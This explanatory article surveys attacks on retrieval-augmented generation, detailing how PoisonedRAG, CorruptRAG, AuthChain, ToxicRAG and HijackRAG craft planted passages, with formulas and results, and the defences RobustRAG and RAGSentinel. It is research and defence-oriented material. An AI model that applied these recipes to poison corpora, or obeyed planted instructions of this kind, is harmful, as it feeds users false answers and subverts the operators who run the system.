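# Hijacking retrieval-augmented generation to change a model's behaviour

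## How retrieval shapes a model's answers and where an attacker can interfere

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches text relevant to a user's question and gives it to a language model together with the question. The model answers using both the fetched text and what it learned in training. Search engines that write out answers, assistants that read a company's files and research agents that browse the web all work this way. Engineers adopted this design because a model's training stops at some date and covers private or specialised material poorly, whereas anyone in charge of a document collection can add to it or correct it in minutes.

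An outsider who can add or edit a page in the collection (the *corpus*) may also be able to change what the model tells other people without modifying the model itself. A *retrieval hijack* is a change in a model's output that an attacker causes by controlling what the system retrieves. A *poisoned passage* is text that the attacker wrote or altered for this purpose.

### One question, step by step

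Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Before receiving any questions, their system split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. It then ran each passage through an encoder, a small neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The encoder is trained to give texts with related meanings similar embeddings.

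When a question comes in, another encoder turns it into an embedding too. The *retriever* then scores passages by how well their embeddings match that of the question. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, the *top-k*. In symbols, for a question $q$, a corpus $C$, encoders $f_q$ and $f_p$ and a similarity measure Sim:

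$$s(q,p)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\,f_p(p)\big)$$

$$R_k(q;C)=\{\,p\in C : s(q,p)\ \text{is among the}\ k\ \text{highest scores in}\ C\,\}$$

The system joins these passages to the question, usually with the developer's instructions on how to use them. The language model $G$ then writes the answer $a=G(q,R_k(q;C))$. Many current systems rerank the candidate passages before joining them to the question, but the principle is the same.

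Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how long staff have to claim travel expenses, and the assistant retrieves three passages ($k=3$). The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Score | Retrieved before the attack | Retrieved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note: the limit is now 90 days | 0.84 | (not in the corpus) | yes |
| Travel policy: the limit is 30 days | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| How to fill in the claim form | 0.78 | yes | yes |
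| Newsletter: reminder of the 30-day limit | 0.74 | yes | no |
| Rules for booking hotels | 0.69 | no | no |

Before the attack, the model received two passages with the correct limit. Afterwards, it receives one, along with a false passage presented as newer. The planted note only had to score above 0.74, the lowest score among the genuine passages originally retrieved. A large corpus offers little protection, because ten million more documents about other subjects would all score lower and leave the retrieved passages unchanged. Three planted notes scoring above 0.81 would replace all the genuine passages.

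### Why the answer changes while the weights do not

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed when people use the model. In the formula above, they are part of $G$. The attacker changes $C$ but not $G$, so the same function receives different input.

Lewis and colleagues tested how changing a system's documents changes its answers, without retraining the model. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from either date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the dates did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. As the researchers noted, this is an advantage because people can update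 the system by editing its documents, but an attacker could hijack it the same way by putting a false name in them.

An attacker who poisons training data adds bad examples to what a model learns from, and training on them changes the model's weights. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is hard to do when a system uses a model or retriever released by a large technology company. A poisoned passage, by contrast, requires no training. It takes effect once the system indexes it, affects only answers to questions for which the system retrieves it, and stops working when someone deletes it, unless the system has already stored its own false answer. Because the passage doesn't change the weights, inspecting the model alone won't reveal the attack.

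### When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

This matters largely because models, by default, often accept retrieved claims that conflict with their training. The measured rates vary enormously with the set-up.

The highest current figures come from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), in which a sentence asserting a wrong answer preceded each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and the like. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, these models answered only 46 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer to give up. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the rates were just as high for the best-known facts. When the prompt instead told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document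 might contain errors, these three gave the wrong answer from the sentence only 6 to 12% of the time, but two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still gave it in 51 and 71% of cases.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, found far more resistance. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval, took a passage supporting the correct answer, and edited one assertion so that it supported a false one. The table shows how often models switched to the false answer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each range covers group averages for three positions of the false claim in the passage.

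| Systems | Told they may overrule the documents | Told to put the documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other API models | 8.0–12.7% | 20.2–25.3% |
| Four open models of 7–9 billion parameters | 22.5–28.1% | 34.1–42.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.7–40.1% | 44.2–52.2% |

The gap between 98% in one study and around 10 to 25% in the other, for models of similar standing, is probably due in part to the passages. Zhou and colleagues changed one assertion in a text otherwise written around the truth, which can leave clues, whereas an attacker can usually write the whole passage. Jeripity Venkata explains an older disagreement in the same way. Models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in an experiment where researchers swapped names in existing passages, but followed the text about 96% of the time in another that used fluently written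 false passages. The two 2026 studies also used different instructions and questions, and neither separates these causes.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 smaller open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models relied more on what they had learned in training. But rephrasing the question could by itself shift the result by tens of points, which is good reason to distrust any single figure for how often models repeat false claims from the text they are given.

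Misleading context can make a model much less accurate. One model in *When Context Misleads* (2026) answered 92.8% of a benchmark's questions correctly from memory, but only 36.0% when given misleading context. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered instead of declining in 2,350 cases after being given a misleading passage. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of those cases, gave a different wrong answer in 36.2%, and answered correctly in 4.3%.

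Models need some of this deference to answer correctly about events after their training. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has to let a retrieved match report overrule its memory to name the current champions. But a well-written lie can look much the same as a true report of a recent change. *DenialRAG* (2026) notes that stronger or newer models may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more often, which would make a bare false assertion somewhat less effective against them.

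### What a poisoned passage has to achieve

Zou and colleagues broke the attacker's problem into two requirements, and most later work uses their terms. The *retrieval condition* is that the retriever return the poisoned passage $p^*$ for the intended question:

$$p^*\in R_k(q;\,C\cup\{p^*\})$$

The *generation condition* requires the model to produce the attacker's desired output $a^*$ when given the poisoned passage $p^*$. Zou and colleagues test this with the poisoned passage as the only context, $G(q,\{p^*\})=a^*$, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. It may still fail if genuine passages in the same prompt contradict it.

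The requirements for being retrieved and for changing the model's answer can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will score very high in retrieval but contain no information that could change the answer. A persuasive false article may use so few of the question's terms and ideas that the retriever never returns it.

Two papers from 2023 had each addressed mainly one half of the problem. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) addressed retrieval in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They introduced *corpus poisoning*, in which they started from an ordinary passage and swapped tokens one at a time to bring its embedding closer to those of many questions at once. With Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever they tested, fifty passages tuned on one set of general questions reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in an unrelated financial collection.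 Attacks on other retrievers needed many more passages. The altered passages read unnaturally, and Zou and colleagues found them ineffective at steering a model to a chosen answer.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in content that a model will read so that the model follows them. In ordinary prompt injection the attacker is the person typing, but here that person is the victim, and the instructions arrive in a web page, a document or an email. The researchers demonstrated the attack on several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened a page with the assistant's sidebar switched on, hidden text on the page could redirect the assistant. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker leaves the text for a system to retrieve, from active delivery, such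 as sending an email that an assistant will process. The possible harms included stolen data and unwanted calls to other software, as well as wrong answers.

The attack works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents all as text, and cannot dependably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Fritz (2025), a co-author of the earlier paper, writes in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* that separating data from instructions is a basic requirement of computer security that current models fail to meet.

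A poisoned passage can therefore satisfy the generation condition by stating a falsehood as evidence or by issuing a command. A command is easier for a defender to spot because it looks out of place in an encyclopedia article, while a false date does not. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected injected instructions with few false alarms.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Most published attacks act on the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attacker first intervenes. Sixteen are about extracting private information. In 42 of the other 48, the attacker begins by planting content. In five, the attacker manipulates the query, the ranking or the retriever, and in one, by Greshake and colleagues, the attacker exploits the retrieved text as the model reads it.

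How hard it is to plant content depends on the corpus. Anyone can post on a forum or put up a website, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, though the change lasts only until an editor notices it. To plant content in a company's private files, an attacker must be an insider or someone whose emails or shared documents the system accepts.

Control of the query is usually a stronger assumption, because the attacker must get between the user and the retriever. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) alters the query as well as poisoning the corpus. Control of the retriever means tampering with the component that does the scoring, for instance by giving it a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the question contains a particular word or feature, called the *trigger*. Adding a backdoor this way changes the retriever's weights but not the language model's.

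Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has access to the internal parameters of the component under attack and can calculate which wording changes will raise a passage's score. Such access can be realistic, since many systems use retrievers that anyone can download. A *black-box* attacker lacks that access, but researchers define the term differently. In the black-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it. In *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker lacks the parameters but knows the retriever's architecture. An attacker on the open web may be able to query the same search engine that the target uses. Because "black-box" covers all these cases, two results with that label may not be comparable. White-box access to one retriever may also be of little help against another. The passages that Zhong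 and colleagues tuned for one model worked against similar models on fewer than 0.5% of questions.

### Measuring success

Papers usually report the *attack success rate* as their main result. This is the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted, and its meaning depends on how the researchers score an output. *PIDP-Attack* counts a success whenever the response contains the attacker's chosen answer as an exact string. That rule is simple and repeatable, but it would also count a response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) therefore also reports how often another language model judges that the response endorses the answer. Zhong and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the top-k, regardless of how a model would then respond.

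The *exposure rate* keeps that earlier step apart: it is the share of runs in which poisoned text is returned to the model. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write the relation for an attack meant to get some product or name mentioned in a report. With $E$ for exposure and $M$ for the mention,

$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[M\mid E]$$

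which holds because, in their experiments, the name never appeared without exposure. If a model repeats poisoned text in 80% of the runs where it receives it, but a search engine returns that text in only one run out of ten, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. With a fixed corpus and a known question, an attacker can often push exposure close to certainty. On the live web a search engine decides, and its results shift from one query to the next. The 97.6 to 99.1% that Jeripity Venkata measured is an estimate of $\Pr[M\mid E]$ alone, since the false sentence stood in every prompt.

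## PoisonedRAG: false passages planted for chosen questions

The retrieval and generation conditions come from an attack called PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks some questions in advance, picks a false answer to each, and adds a few passages per question to the corpus. Zou and colleagues allow this attacker very little else: no view of the existing corpus and no way to query the language model. They write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. With questions $q_1,\dots,q_M$, false answers $a^*_1,\dots,a^*_M$ and $N$ planted passages per question, the attacker wants the set of planted passages $\Gamma$ that maximises

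$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\,G\big(q_i,\,R_k(q_i;\,C\cup\Gamma)\big)=a^*_i\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker can't solve this directly. The standard method is to calculate how each small change in the text affects the output and keep the changes that help, which requires the language model's parameters. Even with the parameters, this would take a lot of computation, and text tuned against one model might fail on another. Zou and colleagues instead used a heuristic. They built each passage from two parts and designed each part to satisfy one of the two conditions.

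### Building the passage

The passage $p^*=S\oplus I$ consists of two texts joined end to end, with $I$ carrying the false answer. To create $I$, the attacker has a language model write about thirty words supporting that answer, then gives the model the text and the question to check whether it gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again. GPT-4 needed 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question set.

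$S$ gets the passage retrieved. In the black-box version the attacker simply uses the question itself as $S$, on the reasoning that no text resembles a question more than the question does. In the white-box version the attacker starts from the question and, much as Zhong and colleagues did, swaps tokens to bring the embedding of the whole passage closer to that of the question:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\,f_p(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

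This takes about 26 seconds per passage and leaves a garbled opening. A variant that only substitutes synonyms keeps the text readable but takes more than a minute.

Access to the retriever's parameters gains the attacker surprisingly little. On one question set both versions succeeded 97% of the time, and on another the black-box version succeeded 99% of the time and the white-box version 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box version's token swaps slightly damage the passage's meaning, and that a passage opening with the user's exact question also has more influence on the model's answer. Keeping a retriever's parameters secret is therefore poor protection against someone who can guess what users will ask.

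### What the experiments found

The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections: Natural Questions, with 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with 5,233,329, also from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, with 8,841,823 from web pages. GPT-4 generated the false answers, and the researchers checked by hand that they were false. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. Without an attack, it answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly.

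The attack with black-box passages succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions set, 99% of HotpotQA and 91% of MS-MARCO when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, the lowest rate was 88%. Replacing the default retriever, Contriever, with either of two others changed the Natural Questions result by at most two percentage points. These models are now about three years old, and the tests can't show how a current model would respond.

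The baselines show why both parts of the passage matter. These are the results on Natural Questions, again with five planted texts per question:

| Planted text | Share of the top 5 that was planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Tokens tuned to the retriever (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 99% | 1% |
| Tokens tuned to make a model output the false answer | 0% | 2% |
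| An instruction that quotes the question and dictates the answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false text $I$ alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

How much $S$ adds depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, the false text reached 100% without $S$, because the retriever already returned nearly all of it.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. When they read the responses themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. One reason is that the model that wrote the planted texts sometimes set the falsehood in an alternate universe. Asked who composed a piece of music, the answering model would then name the composer in that universe, followed by the real one.

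Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against more elaborate systems. Against Self-RAG, which uses a model trained to judge when and how to use retrieved text, and CRAG, which grades the passages first, the black-box attack succeeded 73 to 87% of the time. Against an agent that searches in several steps, it succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets. The agent writes its own search queries, which probably match the planted wording less closely. A larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages made almost no difference, with success rates of 94 to 100%.

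The black-box passages also changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, and were retrieved for 0.3% of them. An operator who checks the system on a general set of test questions would therefore see nothing wrong.

### Rewording the question and filtering odd text

Rewording the question before retrieval only partly defends against the attack, even though the black-box passage opens with the question's exact wording. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Retrievers are built to match meaning across different wordings, so a paraphrased question still retrieves most of the planted text.

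PoisonedRAG also tested filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. Any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the clean ones. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4 wrote most of the planted text and the rest is an ordinary question. The test is hard to reproduce because the paper names cl100k_base as the model behind the scores, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens without assigning them probabilities. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because each planted passage was worded differently.

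### Five false passages out of five, or one

On average, 4.8 of the five passages that the model received came from the attacker. The 97% success rate therefore reflects a model reading almost only planted text, even though the attacker's five texts sat in a database of 2.7 million.

Zou and colleagues list a failed attack on a question about who wrote the song "What Child Is This?" William Chatterton Dix wrote the words in 1865, but the attacker wanted the model to answer John Newton. If an attacker plants five passages and all of them outrank the genuine ones, the prompt contains five texts naming Newton and none naming Dix, so the model has only its memory to point it to Dix. If the attacker plants one, four genuine passages stay in the prompt. If two of those name Dix and the other two are about carols in general, two passages support Dix and one supports Newton. In the actual failure,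 GPT-4 received a genuine passage naming Dix along with the planted text, and it answered Dix.

Zou and colleagues measured this by fixing how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

| Planted passages in the top 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

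When only one of the five retrieved passages is planted, the attack still succeeds about half the time, probably because many genuine passages don't answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model check the top five passages that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. So a single planted passage often competes with only one or two relevant ones.

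Retrieving more passages helps for the same reason, but less than you would expect from the share of passages that are planted. With five planted passages among fifty, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

### Succeeding with a single passage

Zhang and colleagues argue that outnumbering the genuine passages is unrealistic, because every extra passage takes effort and raises the risk of detection. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one passage per question. The passage begins with the question, then presents the correct answer as an outdated claim that many texts still repeat and the false answer as the latest finding. Genuine passages that give the correct answer then look like the outdated texts it describes, which helps the attacker. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is seldom difficult. In a second version, a language model rewrites the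 passage as more natural prose, so that it may also affect answers to related questions.

Against four GPT models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85 to 97% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 52 to 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG restricted to one passage. Correct knowledge expansion, a stronger form of retrieving more passages as a defence, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG's only from about 96% to 80%. The researchers also asked a language model to spot the planted texts. It caught 95% of injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones, so it did worse than guessing against CorruptRAG.

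Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, use a different method to make the model rely on a planted passage. Their attack, AuthChain, identifies what the question asks for, the things it mentions and how they are related. A language model then writes a single passage that covers every link and so answers the whole question. This helps the attack when a question needs several facts combined, because the genuine passages may each contain only part of the answer. The planted passage also includes a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

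A separate experiment isolates the effect of that endorsement. Chang and colleagues used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, and made false documents by changing the answer in genuine ones. When three quarters of the documents given to GPT-4o were genuine, the false ones succeeded 2.5% of the time. Adding the invented signs of authority to the false documents raised their success rate to 46.1%.

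AuthChain's average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. InstructRAG, a defence that has the model explain which passages support an answer, lowered the success rate to 25–60%. AstuteRAG, a defence that has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, lowered it to 11–52%. Three rounds of related conversation before the question also lowered the rate with GPT-3.5, from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because the earlier turns contained support for the correct answer.

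The most recent of these attacks tells a story. In Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, the passage concedes the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that have supposedly accepted the new one. Success ranged from 61 to 91% over three question sets and four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks with one passage each, which allows a comparison across papers on Natural Questions:

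| Attack, one passage per question | Tested by Zhang and colleagues | Tested by Chang and colleagues | Tested by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 44–67% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG | 85–97% | not tested | 47–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 74–81% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | 86–91% |

CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG each rank first in their own authors' comparison. The evidence seems solid that PoisonedRAG does consistently worse than these newer methods when it has only one passage, but not for how the newer methods rank against each other. ToxicRAG led its strongest rival by 0 to 11 points, in single runs where different attacks may have faced different questions. The corpora were also tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, and nearly half of the retrieved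 passages were planted, including some meant for other questions.

On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, at least one ToxicRAG passage reached the model for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on 61 to 63%. So when the model received planted text, it gave the false answer more than nine times out of ten. PoisonedRAG passages reached the model more often, for 88% of questions, but succeeded on only 34 to 43%. On these questions, ToxicRAG's far more persuasive text more than made up for being retrieved less often.

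### Reading each passage separately

The main defence against all these attacks is to give each retrieved passage its own prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It has the model answer the question separately from each passage, then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the individual answer based on it.

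The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the system can take a vote. Suppose it retrieves $k$ passages and the attacker controls at most $k'$ of them. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top $k-k'$ genuine passages always remain. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the votes that these give to the leading answer and the runner-up. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the result can't change if

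$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

In the carol example, one of the ten passages is planted. If four of the nine genuine passages lead to Dix, one leads to someone else and four lead to "I don't know", Dix is three votes ahead, and the planted passage cannot overturn that, whatever its wording. If only one genuine passage leads to Dix and the rest give no answer, the planted passage can force a tie, and the guarantee no longer holds.

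Free-text answers need more care, because "Dix" and "the words are by W. C. Dix" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. Say the threshold is three and one passage is planted. A keyword that appears in three genuine answers always survives. One that appears in two survives only if the attacker chooses to add to it. "Newton", if no genuine answer contains it, reaches a count of one and disappears. To certify a question, the defender tries every combination of the keywords in the middle group, generates the answer for each, and records the worst:

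$$\tau(q)=\min_{P'}\ \mathrm{score}\big(\text{answer to } q \text{ from } P'\big)$$

Here $P'$ ranges over every set of retrieved passages the attacker could cause. There are infinitely many such sets, but the calculation is feasible because the list of keywords that could survive is short. When the middle group has more than about 15 keywords, the procedure stops and certifies nothing. For longer responses, a second version adds up the probabilities that the separate passages give to each possible next token. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so its influence is bounded there too.

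On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary system. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38% of the questions, no attacker within the limit can prevent a correct answer, even one who knows the defence, the model and the question. The other 33% that it normally answers correctly may or may not be vulnerable. When Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG and injected instructions, attack success fell from over 90% to around 10%.

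The guarantee covers any text, so it also applies to CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG, whether or not the tests included them. CorruptRAG seems especially unlikely to beat this defence. Its passage works by discrediting the other passages, but here the model never reads them together, and the passage gets only one vote however persuasive it is.

But the guarantee holds only if at most $k'$ of the retrieved passages are planted. Xiang and colleagues focus on one planted passage among ten, arguing that a search engine's ranking makes it hard to take over many top results. PoisonedRAG's original set-up, with five planted passages in a top five, far exceeds that limit. Xiang and colleagues also point out that when planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, even a careful human reader couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Many questions have only one or two useful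 passages, which probably explains much of the gap between 71% and 38%.

Answering from each document separately also reduces accuracy, because a question that requires combining two documents is difficult to answer from either one alone. The defender can answer from groups of passages instead, but then one planted passage spoils its whole group, and a single group containing every passage is the same as ordinary RAG.

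### Filtering by consensus before the model answers

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to keep the protection of a majority while letting the model read several passages together. They run a separate encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and record how much each passage shifts the encoder's internal state. After subtracting the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, they have one vector $z_i$ per passage. Genuine passages tend to cluster, and planted ones tend to lie apart. The centre of the cluster is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

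$$c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z_i-x\rVert$$

A few extreme vectors can shift an ordinary average far, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as fewer than half the vectors are corrupt. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its distance from the geometric median and from its nearest neighbours, drops the outliers, and gives the model at most half of the retrieved passages in a single prompt.

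Quan and colleagues compared the defences with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. The ranges cover three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct without attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct without attack | HotpotQA: attack success | Seconds per Natural Questions query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69–78% | 38–40% | 71–76% | 51–61% | 0.49 |
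| RobustRAG | 63–67% | 6–18% | 55–57% | 23–34% | 3.15 |
| RAGSentinel | 63–71% | 3–6% | 61–69% | 6–11% | 0.99 |

RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to require combining facts from several documents. The two defences were much closer on MS-MARCO, where RobustRAG was better on both measures with one model. RAGSentinel also lowered accuracy on unattacked questions, from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO with Llama 3.1.

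Quan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for RAGSentinel, but it is weaker than RobustRAG's. RobustRAG's guarantee requires only a limit on the number of planted passages, and the defender can check whether a given question is safe. RAGSentinel's also assumes that genuine passages lie close together in the encoder's space and that planted ones lie far enough away. Nobody can verify this for a live question without already knowing which passages are planted, and an attacker might write a passage that violates it. When attackers knew the whole procedure, their success rate on HotpotQA rose only from 8% to 11%. But these attackers couldn't query the encoder, even though the default encoder is public. Quan and colleagues leave defending against attackers who can query it as an open problem.

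In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland keep all the passages in one prompt but block the model's attention between them, so that it can't use one passage to interpret another. This avoids the repeated calls, and combining it with existing defences significantly improved them, but it requires control over the model's internals, which users of a commercial API don't have. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a method of combining passages with a certified upper limit on how far planted text can shift the meaning of the result. It also includes a minimum accuracy in the defender's objective, because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero.

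Voting and consensus filters need most of the passages to be genuine, and RAGSentinel did worse as that majority shrank. With two planted passages among ten, attack success stayed below 14% on all three question sets. With four or more, the attacker's chosen wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

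## HijackRAG: planted passages that give the model instructions

A PoisonedRAG passage contains a false answer to the user's question, and the attack works when the model accepts it. An attacker can also write a passage containing instructions to ignore the question and do something else, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. HijackRAG (Zhang et al., 2024) adapts this attack to RAG systems by adding text that gets the passage retrieved.

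An attacker who plants instructions can use the same one in every passage instead of inventing a plausible falsehood for each question. The output doesn't have to be an answer either, and Zhang and colleagues list spam, coaxing personal details out of the user and revealing the developer's hidden prompt as possible goals. Genuine passages are also less of an obstacle. In the carol example, an article naming Dix is evidence against a planted passage naming Newton, but no article about carols is evidence against an instruction to print unrelated text.

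But planted instructions are easier to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people rated small samples of planted texts for fluency on a five-point scale. HijackRAG's texts averaged 1.2 and PoisonedRAG's averaged 4.5.

### The three parts of the passage

A HijackRAG passage joins three texts end to end:

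$$p^*=T_{\text{ret}}\oplus T_{\text{hij}}\oplus T_{\text{ins}}$$

The *instruction text* $T_{\text{ins}}$ specifies the output the attacker wants. The *hijack text* $T_{\text{hij}}$ diverts the model from the user's question so that it follows the instruction instead. The *retrieval text* $T_{\text{ret}}$ gets the whole passage into the top-k. The first two together are meant to satisfy the generation condition, and the third the retrieval condition.

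Zhang and colleagues took their hijack texts from HackAPrompt, a public competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to make language models misbehave. They removed the long, irrelevant and near-duplicate ones and turned the rest into templates.

In the black-box version, the retrieval text is the user's question, as in PoisonedRAG. The attacker then tries each hijack text in the passage, measures how similar the whole passage is to the question, and keeps the five best. The published algorithm measures similarity with the retriever's question and passage encoders, so an attacker would need to run those encoders or a stand-in, which PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker doesn't need to do.

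The white-box version swaps tokens, like PoisonedRAG's. Running the encoder on every possible replacement would be slow, so the attacker estimates the effect of each from the gradient. If $e_v$ is the vector that the encoder uses for token $v$, the best replacement for token $t$ is approximately

$$t'=\arg\max_{v}\ e_v^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\,f_p(p^*)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the token's vector would raise the similarity fastest. The formula picks the token whose vector lies furthest in that direction.

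### What each part contributes

The researchers took 100 questions with specific answers from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. For each question, they planted five passages and the system retrieved five. Three open models wrote the answers, LLaMA 2 (13 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 billion) and ChatGLM3 (6 billion). The planted instruction was always to print the same harmless phrase, unrelated to the questions.

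They measured retrieval with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of retrieved passages that are planted, and recall $R$ is the share of planted passages that the system retrieves:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It equals 1 when the five planted passages fill all five places. These are the results with LLaMA 3:

| Planted text | Natural Questions: F1 | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: success | MS-MARCO: success |
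|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts, black-box | 0.99 | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| All three parts, white-box | 1.00 | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Without the hijack text | 0.99 | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Without the retrieval text | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary injected instruction | 0.90 | 60% | 31% | 61% |

Without the retrieval text, the system never returned the planted passages, so the model never received the instruction. Without the hijack text, planted passages made up almost all the retrieved results, but the model printed the phrase for only 23% of the Natural Questions set. So even a small 2024 model usually didn't follow an instruction that lacked the hijack text, though almost all the passages it received were planted.

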